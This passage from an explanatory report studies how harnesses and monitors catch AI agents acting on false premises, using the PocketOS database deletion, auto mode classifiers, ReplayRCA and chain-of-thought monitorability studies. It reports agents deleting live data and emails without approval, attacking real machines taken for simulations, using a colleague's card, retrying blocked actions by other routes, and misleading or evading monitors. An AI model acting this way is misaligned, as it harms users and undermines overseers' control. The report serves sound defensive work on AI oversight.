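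Reports differ on the recovery too, mainly because Crane wrote his post before it happened. PocketOS was then running on a three-month-old backup, and Techzine reported that the company could not fully recover the data from recent months. Railway later restored the data. Abdelwahab says PocketOS has all of it back, and Crane confirmed the restoration, though he doesn't say in his published remarks whether anything was missing. According to *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), both Crane and Railway's chief executive said the restoration took 30 minutes once the two were in contact. By then Crane had spent a day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while people were arriving to collect their cars.

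The backups seemed to have been deleted along with the data. Crane blamed Railway for storing a volume's backups in the volume itself. Abdelwahab says that Railway also kept off-site copies for disasters, but that the deletion cascaded and made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. PocketOS could recover only with a copy that it didn't know about and couldn't restore by itself. An operator should classify an action as reversible only if its own staff know how to reverse it and have tried doing so.

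The two companies also disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including tokens tied to a single project or environment, but concedes that Railway's token creation process didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access. Most of the narrower kinds limit where a token works, but Crane also wanted to limit what it can do. PocketOS needed a token that could change web addresses but not delete volumes.

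Railway already had a safeguard that would have kept the data. Anyone who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to change their mind, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a Railway employee explained this difference to another customer, who had lost a volume eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway added the same delay to its API.

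### When a check is worth its cost

An operator can decide whether to hold an action by comparing expected costs. Let p be the chance that the premise behind the action is false, and L the loss if the action then goes ahead. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. A check that catches a false premise with probability q, in time to prevent the whole loss, reduces the expected loss to p × (1 − q) × L but adds its own cost, c. The check is worth making when

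p × q × L > c.

Suppose an agent is about to delete a storage volume. The operator estimates a 0.5% chance that the volume is live, an 80% chance that a check would reveal this, and a $200,000 loss if a live volume is deleted. The check avoids an expected loss of 0.005 × 0.8 × $200,000 = $800. If the engineer's time for the check costs $15, the deletion should wait. If the volume holds only files that someone could rebuild for $200, the check avoids an expected loss of $0.80, and the engineer should skip it. With the same probabilities, the check breaks even at a loss of $3,750.

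The estimate of p is usually the weakest. Few operators have records of how often a particular premise turns out to be false, and the agent's stated confidence is no substitute because agents badly overestimate their own success. Nor is the 19.2% that Zhang and colleagues found, since they chose tasks to provoke violations. A poor estimate matters less when the potential loss is large. With $200,000 at stake, the $15 check pays for itself until p falls below about one in 10,700. In the middle range, where a loss might be a few thousand dollars, a poor estimate of p can change the decision.

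Errors in q are easier to overlook. An engineer who approves the deletion of "orders-test" after reading only the folder's name has seen the same misleading evidence as the agent. For that error, q is close to zero, so the hold delays the work and adds almost no protection. The 0.8 figure is believable only for a check that uses different evidence, such as which site sends orders to the folder.

L must be the loss that would result if the agent's premise were false. If the PocketOS agent had set L itself, it would have used the value of a staging volume and correctly concluded from that value that no check was worthwhile. The operator should estimate what the same command would destroy if the agent had mistaken the target, including the backups.

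The cost c includes false alarms as well as the time a check takes. If the check stops 5% of good actions and each delay costs $200, false alarms add about $10 per action. Automatically comparing two identifiers may cost less than a cent, which would make it worthwhile even for the $200 deletion.

The formula uses averages, so it suits a company that can absorb an occasional bad loss. A company that would go bankrupt from one deletion should pay more for a check than the formula gives. When the loss is someone's life or health, a dollar figure for L is a poor basis for skipping a check.

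### Permissions, confirmations, delays, dry runs and undo

Narrow permissions are the most dependable way for an operator to limit the damage from a false premise, because they work whatever the agent believes. If the token at PocketOS had covered only web addresses, Railway would have refused the deletion. *PAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues) proposes permissions tied to a single operation, so that a request to pay Bob $100 would authorise only that transfer. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) also aims to match an agent's access to its task.

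Narrow permissions take planning and upkeep. Someone has to predict what the agent will need, and an agent with too little access gets stuck, which tempts people to issue a broad token. Permissions also can't prevent a mistake that involves only permitted actions. The shop's agent needed permission to delete files in "orders-test", and the live orders were in that folder.

Confirmation requires a person to approve an action before the agent takes it. Zhang and colleagues found that agents exceeded their permission in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the runs in which they did not. This is only an association, because agents that ask may be more careful in other ways. The simulated user was also always available and refused every forbidden action an agent proposed. Real people are often away or distracted, and they tire of approving requests.

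A person who sees only the agent's description may also confirm the mistake. Someone at PocketOS who was asked "Delete the staging volume?" would probably have said yes. A useful prompt would come from the harness or the host and show the volume's identifier, the services that use it and the time of the last change. Crane wants a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a reply from a separate device.

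Telling an agent to wait for approval doesn't guarantee that it will, because nothing enforces the instruction. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until she agreed. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the instruction was apparently lost when the agent condensed her large inbox to fit the model's working memory, and the agent began deleting emails. Prisma, which sells database software, says that its tool refuses the most destructive commands from any agent it detects until a human consents. Prisma argues that this isn't enough and that an agent should be unable to start a catastrophic action at all. The company made that argument while promoting a new version of its product, but the PocketOS case supports the argument.

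Delayed execution accepts a request but carries it out later. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, which predates the PocketOS case, describes a system that marks a volume for deletion, emails the administrators and waits 48 hours for someone to cancel before deleting it. This requires two extra days of storage, and waiting can itself do harm, such as by leaving a leaked password in use. A delay also helps only if someone notices in time. If a volume is marked for deletion on a Friday afternoon, people have until Sunday afternoon to notice. That is long enough if the website has gone down, but perhaps not if the volume holds an archive that people open once a quarter. Abdelwahab's sample code deletes the volume immediately unless the request specifies a delay. Delaying by default would be safer, because an agent that thinks a deletion is harmless has no reason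 to ask for a delay.

Railway's website offers a dry run called staged changes, which a user can review and discard before anything takes effect. A preview takes work to build and read, and it lists only the effects its designers thought to include. PocketOS would not have learned about the backups from a preview that read "one volume deleted". The environment may also change between the preview and the action, which engineers call a time of check to time of use problem. The harness should therefore repeat the important comparisons immediately before the action runs.

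Undo reduces the loss, L, but doesn't prevent the action. With a tested backup kept elsewhere, a deletion that would have destroyed a company's records may cause only an hour's interruption, and the expected saving from a check may fall below its cost. The operator must pay for storage and regularly practise restoring the data. Undo doesn't help once customers have read an email, and a backup offers little protection if the same credential can delete it. In October 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season and months of work.

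These measures work best together. At PocketOS, a narrowly scoped token would have prevented the deletion, and a delay would have made it easy to cancel. If both had failed, a separate backup under the company's own control would still have shortened the disruption.

### Continuing while one action waits

Holding one action doesn't have to stop the whole task. The harness can record which steps depend on which others. When it holds an action, it also holds every later step that needs the result and lets the rest continue. While the shop's deletion waits, the agent can still write the script for the next trial and prepare invented orders in a new folder, but it can't load those orders into "orders-test" or start the trial.

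The record has to include premises as well as results. Suppose the agent also plans to reset the payment records linked to "orders-test". The reset doesn't have to wait for the deletion, but it is safe only if the folder holds test data. A harness that tracked only results would let the reset run and damage the live shop while an engineer was still checking whether the folder was live. After the check, the harness can release every action that depended on the premise if it was true, or cancel them all and tell the agent which belief was false.

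Work the agent does while it waits for a check should be easy to discard, since the check may show that the plan was wrong. For example, the agent can write to a separate copy instead of the originals. Railway's delayed deletion works similarly, with each pending deletion waiting in its own background process while the rest of the system keeps running.

How the harness tells the agent about a hold probably matters too. In *Agent Meltdowns*, refused permissions were among the obstacles that led agents into harmful workarounds, and an agent may respond to a hold the same way. The harness can give the agent something else to do by replying that the action is pending and listing the work that can continue. It should also apply the hold to other ways of producing the same effect. Otherwise an agent that can't delete a volume with one tool may find a token and delete it with another.

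### The cost to autonomy

People use agents so that they don't have to watch them, and an agent that stops for approval overnight may have finished nothing by morning. After the deletion, Crane told ABC News that he was still "extremely bullish" on AI and would use it every day. A company that held every action for approval would give up most of what he values in AI. If each check costs $15, checking an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would cost $15,000 a day.

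That doesn't follow from the formula, because most of those actions are edits and searches for which a human check would cost far more than it saved. If four of the 1,000 need a human check, the daily cost is $60, and other work can continue during the wait. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents finished the task without exceeding their permission in about three-quarters of runs. However, the designers had made sure that there was always a permitted way to finish the task, and in real work there may not be one.

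The objection is stronger where a large share of the actions are both urgent and risky. An agent that repairs a failing website at night loses much of its value if it has to wake an engineer before each repair. The operator can instead approve limits in advance. For example, the agent might be able to restart any server and switch traffic between servers, but have no credential that can delete a volume. It could then make repairs without waking an engineer, and a mistaken repair might take the site down for a while but could not erase its data.

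## Checking the agent's premises while it works

Holding an action gives the harness time to check whether the agent's premises for it are correct. The evidence must come from outside the agent.

### Checking one premise

A premise check has four steps. The harness identifies the premise behind the action, gets evidence about it from a source the agent doesn't control, compares the two, and then allows the action, keeps it on hold or escalates it to a person.

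*StateMirror* (2026), which looks for mistaken tool calls by programming agents, writes the comparison in symbols. Let a be a proposed action and s the state of the workspace just before it runs. The set φ(a) contains the statements that the action depends on, such as "this file exists", and ψ(p, s) tests statement p against the workspace. The false premises are then

H(a, s) = {p | p ∈ φ(a), ψ(p, s) = false},

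and one false statement is enough to mark the call as mistaken. A program can look up files, folders and installed packages directly. Someone has to write down facts about ownership and permission before a program can test them.

A test may also fail to produce an answer. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) uses a checker that returns true, false or unknown. The checker only reads the system, so it is safe to run again. The paper runs it after an action to see whether the action took effect, but the same three results also suit a check beforehand. If every premise is true, the harness allows the action. If one is false, the hold stays in place and the harness reports to the agent which belief was wrong. If the result is unknown, a person has to find out whether the premise is true.

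Suppose an agent asks to empty a database that its settings call "orders-test", on the premise that no live service uses it. The harness uses its own credentials to get the permanent identifier from the database server, then compares it with the identifier that the live site's configuration points to. If the two match, the database is live and the deletion stays on hold. If they differ, another live service might still use the database, so the harness also checks the company's inventory of production systems and looks for recent customer traffic. If the harness can't read the configuration, it escalates.

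*Look Before You Leap* (2026) separates exact checks, whose failures always indicate a real error, from comparisons with an imperfect reference, which produce all the false alarms. A match with the live site's identifier is exact. Recent traffic is only a clue, because a load test also produces traffic and a live archive may get none for a month. In *Look Before You Leap*, the action goes ahead when a check is inconclusive, but escalating is safer when the action is an irreversible deletion.

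In the second example, an agent in a security exercise tries to attack a machine on a network. The premise is that the organisers have permitted attacks on the machine at this address. The evidence is a list of permitted addresses that the organisers wrote before the exercise and stored where the agent can't edit it. When the agent tries to connect, the harness allows the connection only if the address is on the list. If the agent makes a plausible case for adding an address, the organisers decide whether to add it.

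This check would be useless if it tested the wrong premise. Anthropic replayed the moment when Opus 4.7 found the real company whose name nearly matched its target's. The model then used the company's site in about 69% of replays, sometimes only to read pages. Adding a registration record that showed an established business barely changed the rate, to 67%, so checking whether the company was real would not have helped. A banner on the company's system saying access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and a note from the operator forbidding access reduced it to zero.

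The harness also has to repeat the check for each new target. When Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run with only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, the model never attacked the machines it had found. But it always started looking for other, simulated targets, and it could have mistaken another real machine for a simulated one.

The check should run in the part of the harness that executes tool calls. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) first restricted an agent's tools based on its apparent phase of work, but this did not reliably enforce the required verification. It then used a simple rule that blocked any call to change data until the verification had succeeded, and this did enforce it.

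### Rules, judges and tests of the environment

Fixed rules, judges and direct tests catch different false premises. A fixed rule checks for something specific in the action, such as a deletion command or an address that isn't on a list. A judge is a model trained or prompted to decide whether an action seems dangerous or goes beyond the request. A direct test examines the system the action will affect rather than how the action looks.

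| What the agent is wrong about | Fixed rule | Model as judge | Direct test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment: it takes a live system for a test | Only by holding every action of that type | If the request or command gives it away | Yes, from configuration or traffic |
| Identity: it has the wrong system or person | If the rule contains the right identifier | If the target differs visibly from the request | Yes, by comparing identifiers |
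| Scope: it lacks permission | Yes, if someone has written a list | Often, but less reliably when the request is vague | Only if a system records the permission |
| Consequences: it overlooks an effect | Only effects that the command names | Only effects that the model can predict | Yes, if the effect shows up in a rehearsal |

One way to check a command is to rehearse it on a copy. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) present Caper, which takes a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the command there and records the effects. A language model then compares a short report of those effects with the user's task. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

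One example is a command that removes old build files and recompiles a program. A separate file in the workspace determines what it removes. In one workspace it deletes only files that the computer can rebuild, and in another it deletes the source code and its history. The command is identical in both, so a rule or judge that checks only the command can't distinguish the two cases.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper and six existing systems on 102 harmless-looking tasks that required tools with hidden harmful behaviour. Harm occurred in 7.8% of these tasks with Caper, and in between 35.3% and 94.1% with the other systems. Each task also had a twin with the same command and a harmless tool. Caper blocked only 1.0% of the twins, which shows that it wasn't simply blocking more commands. On another collection of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 6.7% with Caper and in at least 14.8% with the other systems.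 The first test favours a method that runs the tool, because the designers put the harm there, and each system attempted each task only once.

A rehearsal can't safely include actions that affect anything outside the copy, since restoring a snapshot doesn't unsend an email or bring back a deleted volume at a cloud host. Caper therefore disables the network and reports attempted connections. It would have shown that the PocketOS agent was trying to contact Railway, but not what the request would delete there. A copy also doesn't show who depends on the data. A rehearsal of the shop's deletion would report the several thousand deleted orders that the engineer asked for.

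### How Claude Code's auto mode judges actions

Auto mode is a setting in Claude Code that replaces most requests for the user's approval with a classifier, a model that decides which actions to block. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier checks shell commands, web requests and most other actions, but not reading, searching or editing files inside the project. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material again and reasons before deciding.

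Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for its own action, and removes tool outputs mainly because an attacker could plant instructions in them. More than twenty default rules describe what to block, such as mass deletion, disabling logs and changing shared resources that the agent didn't create. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user how to proceed, or ends the run if no user is present.

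Anthropic tuned auto mode's classifier partly to catch honest mistakes, such as an agent treating a shared resource as its own test copy. In one example, a user wrote "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Auto mode doesn't need to establish who owns the job to block the deletion, because the user never named that job and the agent was guessing.

The classifier had a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but, like the agent, wrongly treated something in the session as consent. For example, it treated a user's request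 to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

Vague requests may produce many more such misses. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test of 253 actions, which used deliberately ambiguous requests. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. Counting only the types of action that go to the classifier, the miss rate was 70.3%. This is a second-hand account of a test designed to be difficult, and the summary notes that the figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%.

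*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared a newer version of auto mode with people in August 2026. Anthropic showed each of 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of the commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. A command that looks dangerous by itself is easier to catch than a normal command aimed at the wrong system. Anthropic has since begun to give the classifier facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work that a command would discard. After changes mainly of this kind, the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%.

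Anthropic ran auto mode, a Claude Code safeguard, over recordings of its three main incidents. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 7% of the internal research model's. In a small number of replays, Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying a similar action another way, and was blocked again. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company and went back to gathering information. The internal model rarely resumed its attack after a block, but auto mode blocked so few of its actions that Anthropic doubts the safeguard would have reliably prevented harm.

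The internal model's run may have looked too much like a normal exercise, as Anthropic suggests, but the classifier's limited input probably mattered too. Mythos 5's tool calls to PyPI, email providers and payment services stood out by themselves, while the internal model's scans and password attempts were wrong only because of who owned the machines. The classifier received neither a list of permitted machines nor any tool outputs, so it had little to compare an address with. A fixed rule with a list of permitted addresses would have stopped the connection.

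### Letting a monitor replace one action

Blocking an action leaves the agent to find a better one. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested monitors that could supply the better action. Their agents worked in the simulated back office of an online retailer, issuing refunds, cancelling orders, sending emails and correcting stock records. The tasks contained traps such as an outdated policy, two customers with the same name and an important memo with a dull title. An agent that overlooked one could pay the wrong refund while believing it was following the rules.

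The researchers selected 62 recorded runs in which the agent had failed and would usually fail again from the same point, and 25 in which it would usually succeed. Before each irreversible action, the monitor received the run so far and the proposed action, but not the run's outcome. It could let the action proceed or, once per run, replace it with one other action.

To test whether the replacement helped, the researchers then restored the simulation to the moment before the action, carried out the replacement and let the same agent continue alone. They did this five times, and another five times with the agent's original action. The difference between the two success rates is the effect of the intervention, so recoveries that would have happened anyway don't count in the monitor's favor. The net score averages this effect over all 87 runs and deducts five points for each interruption.

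| Monitor | Failing runs in which it intervened | Gain in success on failing runs | Successful runs in which it intervened | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 | 21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 | 19.7 |
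| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 | 18.1 |

The monitors intervened in at least 95% of the failing runs but raised the success rate by only 31 to 46 percentage points, so they were much better at noticing that something was wrong than at fixing it. The difference between the top two monitors was not statistically significant, and one of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, is a small model that anyone can download and run.

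Needless interventions did no harm on average. Their mean effect on the successful runs was between zero and 0.8 points, because the agent usually still finished the task correctly. An individual intervention could still do harm. In a second part of the study, where models diagnosed completed runs, Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the amount of a refund, and success fell from three continuations out of five to none.

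In that second part, each model read the whole run, knew that it had failed and could change any step. GPT-6.1 Sol gained 45.2 points on the 62 failures, 14.5 more than it gained as a live monitor. For the other three models tested in both roles, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Gemini 3.8 Flash gained 47.1 points afterwards and 45.5 live, GPT-6 Luna gained 37.1 and 32.9, and Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 32.3 and 35.5. Grok 4.7 gained the most of the thirteen models that diagnosed completed runs, at 51.3 points, but none of the differences between pairs of models remained significant after statistical correction.

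In live use, GPT-6.1 Sol intervened earlier than the other monitors, and 81% of its interventions made the agent read something, compared with 41% to 48% for the others. The agent then had to draw the right conclusion itself and could repeat its mistake. An operator who chose a monitor for how well it explained past failures might therefore have chosen the weakest of these five for live work. The evidence comes from one simulation with small models as agents, and some errors in real systems will need more than one correction.

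### Why most alarms can be false

In ReplayRCA, 62 of the 87 runs were failures, so an alarm was likely to be right. In ordinary work, bad actions are much rarer, so even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 20 of which depend on false premises. A monitor that flags 90% of those 20 and 2% of the other 9,980 raises 18 real alarms and about 200 false ones. Only about one alarm in twelve is real, and the monitor misses two of the actions that depend on false premises.

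A second check can reduce the false alarms. Assume that it has the same two rates and makes its errors independently of the first.

| Arrangement | Bad actions caught, of 20 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 18 | 200 | 8% |
| Alarm only if both checks flag the action | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| Alarm if either check flags the action | 20 | 395 | 5% |

Requiring both checks to agree cuts 218 alarms to about 20 but lets about two more bad actions through. Accepting an alarm from either check catches nearly all bad actions but almost doubles the number of alarms. The better choice depends on the action. For an irreversible deletion, the operator may prefer the extra alarms, especially if an automatic test can clear most of them without a person.

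Auto mode, for example, requires its two stages to agree before it flags an action. The first stage alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the real cases in which an agent had gone too far. Adding the second stage reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. With both stages, the 10,000 actions would produce about 57 alarms, 17 of them real, assuming that false premises are as easy to catch as the errors Anthropic tested.

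Anthropic faced the same problem on a larger scale when it searched for incidents. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts, about 2%, which was still too many for people to read. Claude then reviewed those transcripts and narrowed them to the four incidents. But a second pass can't find transcripts that the first one leaves out. Anthropic's earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access, including the January incident.

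### When the monitor shares the agent's error

The calculation for two checks assumed that their errors were independent. If both checks use language models with similar training, the models may misread the same evidence, and then their agreement adds much less.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated among ten models that judged the quality of other systems' work. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where zero means no linear relationship and one means they always err together. The ten judges therefore provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, which matches the standard formula 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21). The correlation was even higher among the study's accurate frontier models, including those from different companies.

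Even a correlation of 0.21 matters a great deal when errors are rare. In the example, if the two checks were independent, they would both flag the same harmless action with probability 0.02², or 0.04%. With the correlation, the probability is 0.02² + 0.21 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.45%. Requiring both checks to agree then leaves about 45 false alarms instead of 4, and the share of alarms that are real falls from 80% to 27%. The correlation between monitors of agents may differ from the one Hossain and colleagues found, so an operator would have to measure it on cases with known answers.

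Changing the supplier or the type of judge may not remove shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer, but also between accurate models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another kind of automated judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when they had more time to reason. The paper's data could not show whether the shared errors came from training, from reading instructions too literally or from unclear standards in the task.

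A monitor similar to the agent can still be useful. In ReplayRCA, agents built on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 41 of the 62 failing runs, yet the same model was one of the two best monitors. As a monitor, it had the same training as those agents but a different task. The same was true of the copies of Mythos 5 that judged Mythos 5's tool outputs without seeing its history. A monitor that also reads the agent's reasoning can adopt the agent's error from it.

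A direct test, where one is available, is a better second check than another model because its errors have different causes from a model's. A model judging the agent's commands may misread one, while a comparison of two server identifiers gives the wrong result only if one of the records is wrong.

However, records can contain the same mistake the agent has made. A harness that checked the design documents for Anthropic's exercises would have confirmed the false claim that the exercises had no internet access. Trying to reach a known outside address from inside the exercise network would have revealed the error before the first model started work.

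## What the agent's visible reasoning shows, and when it misleads

To test the premise behind an action, a harness must first identify it. Agents often write the premise down before they act. Before deleting anything, the shop's agent wrote that the sample data looked realistic. A monitor that read this could have prompted the agent for evidence that the orders were samples.

When Anthropic rebuilt the capture-the-flag scenario as a real simulation, Mythos 5's reasoning included a premise about its situation that a monitor could have checked in every run in which it did severe harm. In 76% of those runs, the model assumed that the whole environment was simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that anyone it met there was a bot or an actor.

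An agent's visible reasoning can reveal a problem even when its actions look ordinary. In one training exercise, Mythos 5 had to buy a ticket, and the only credit card it had access to was a colleague's. It wrote that using the card without clear permission might be financial misuse, then went ahead because this was "a sandbox anyway". A record of the purchase would not include that concern or the reason for setting it aside.

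Reasoning can also help an overseer tell an error from a deliberate act. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) points out that a monitor that sees only actions may be unable to tell an honest mistake from deliberate underperformance. In the tests it reports, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued for monitoring an agent's visible reasoning in a 2025 position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote the paper, and it called the method valuable but "fragile". When an agent is mistaken, the two weaknesses that matter most are that its visible reasoning can leave out what drove an action and that the agent can argue sincerely for something false.

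### When the text leaves out the reason

Researchers call reasoning text faithful if it describes the process that produced the answer. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) cite Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, as evidence that training a model to reason does not reliably make its reasoning text faithful. They add that the text is safer to trust when a task is so hard that the model has to work through it in writing.

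An agent's visible reasoning is of little help in catching false premises, because the agent can adopt most of them without reasoning about them. For example, it can assume that "orders-test" is a test folder without ever mentioning the assumption.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) notes that unfaithful text can still be useful evidence. A monitor doesn't need a complete account of the model's thinking if the text contains enough to reveal the problem. Researchers therefore also measure monitorability, which is how well a monitor can work out what a model did, or why, from the material it receives.

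One way to measure it is to plant a hint in a task and see whether a monitor can detect the hint's influence. Simply counting the successful runs in which the monitor detects it would be unfair, since the model would have succeeded in some of those runs anyway. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) corrects for this with

score = min(F / R, 1),

where F is the share of successful hinted runs in which the monitor reports that the hint mattered, and R is the smallest share of those successes that the hint must have caused. Suppose a model solves 40% of problems without a hint and 70% with one. The hint then accounts for at least 30 of every 70 successes, so R is about 0.43. If the monitor reports the hint's influence in 30% of the successes, the score is 0.30 / 0.43, or about 0.7.

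A monitor that blamed the hint every time would get a perfect score, so the measure needs a penalty for false alarms. OpenAI uses one called g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines as the product of a monitor's success rates on bad and good cases:

g-mean² = (1 − miss rate) × (1 − false-alarm rate).

A monitor with a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 10% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because its false-alarm rate is 100%.

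By this measure, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave a monitor only the model's reasoning, only its actions and outputs, or everything. Astra scored lower than Sol for most text lengths when the monitor read only the reasoning or everything. Astra scored higher when the monitor saw only actions and outputs, though OpenAI attributes some of that advantage to flaws in the tests.

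Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was shorter, more often empty or nearly so, and often lacked the evidence the monitor needed. The gap largely closed in several tests when OpenAI compared texts of equal length, but it remained in a test of destructive actions and in one about health questions. In those two, the planted change affected Astra's answers, but the justification in its reasoning seemed unrelated to the change. In an impossible coding task, Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as ordinary code organisation, whereas Sol was more open about bypassing the constraint. OpenAI considers this consistent with more biased reasoning, but not proof of deliberate concealment.

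Astra can also do more than Sol without written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without it, Astra could solve half of the competition mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes. The figure for Sol was under four minutes. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

Astra also has more control over its reasoning text than Sol or GPT-5.5. OpenAI asked the models to follow rules about the text, such as avoiding certain words or writing only in lower case. For texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI told it to, but apparently not on tasks it could solve only by reasoning in writing.

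OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that its findings come largely from tests that pushed the model to evade monitors, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. But the lower scores in the standard tests don't depend on instructing the model to evade monitors. A model's greater control over its visible reasoning is a weaker warning sign, because *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) found across 12 models that the relationship between control and monitorability varied with the type of control and the type of test.

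### When the text argues for something false

A monitor may miss a false premise if it gets too little text, but even with plenty of text, biased reasoning may persuade it to accept the premise. Howe and Carroll call this bias motivated reasoning and point out that it is independent of faithfulness, since a model can accurately report reasoning that leans towards a conclusion it was already inclined to reach.

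Researchers tested how a model's arguments for its own choices affect a monitor. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, to give a small model, Llama 3 8B, a habit such as choosing an immediate payment over a larger one later. Then they instructed it to do the opposite. As training progressed, the model followed the instructions less often and wrote more strained arguments for its choices. In one case, the instructions asked for the greatest long-term benefit, but the model took the immediate payment and argued that it might not even need the later one.

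The monitor was the same small model without the extra training. Howe and Carroll showed it each answer twice, once alone and once with the reasoning, and counted the violations it flagged in the answer alone but approved after reading the reasoning. The count rose during training in all five settings. When they used a more capable monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the reasoning misled it in at most two of about 60 cases.

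The experiment used one small model, trained only on examples that conflicted with its later instructions, and ran each condition once. It shows that reasoning can mislead a monitor, but not how often that happens in practice. A larger monitor is not a complete solution either, since Anthropic had the same problem with a monitor built on Opus 4.8, a much more capable model than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

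Anthropic runs that monitor on recordings after the event, mainly to detect sabotage but also to detect unusual recklessness. When the monitor's input included the reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's repeated claims that everything was simulated led the monitor to classify the activity as allowed. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the user's messages, the tool calls and the tool outputs, the monitor flagged about 50%.

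The monitor caught the incident involving the internal research model, but Anthropic thinks the monitor probably would have missed it if the model had not noticed the harm and said so in its reasoning. The monitor flagged nothing in the model's messages, tool calls or outputs, perhaps because they didn't show that anyone had been harmed.

| Recording | Monitor with the reasoning | Monitor without the reasoning |
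|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions |
| Internal research model | Caught the incident after the model described the harm | Flagged nothing |
| Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | No published figure |

Anthropic doesn't report how often the same monitor flags a legitimate exercise when it can't read the reasoning, so the 50% for Mythos 5 is hard to interpret. If the monitor flagged half of the actions in every exercise, its alarms would mean little. The internal model's run suggests it doesn't, since that run was also full of hacking and the monitor flagged none of it without the reasoning.

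The internal model began breaking into neighbouring machines at about action 772, but its visible reasoning did not mention that it recognised the real company until action 1,238. A live monitor that relied on that statement would have raised the alarm more than 400 actions after the break-ins began.

### One reader with the reasoning and one without

A monitor that couldn't see the reasoning would have caught Mythos 5 but missed the internal model. An operator can cover both cases by running two monitors, one that sees the reasoning and one that doesn't, and raising an alarm if either flags an action. On the Mythos 5 recording, this arrangement would have flagged between 50% and 51% of actions. It would also have caught the internal model once the model described the harm. If the alarm had required both monitors to flag an action, it would have gone off for at most 1% of Mythos 5's actions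 and none of the internal model's.

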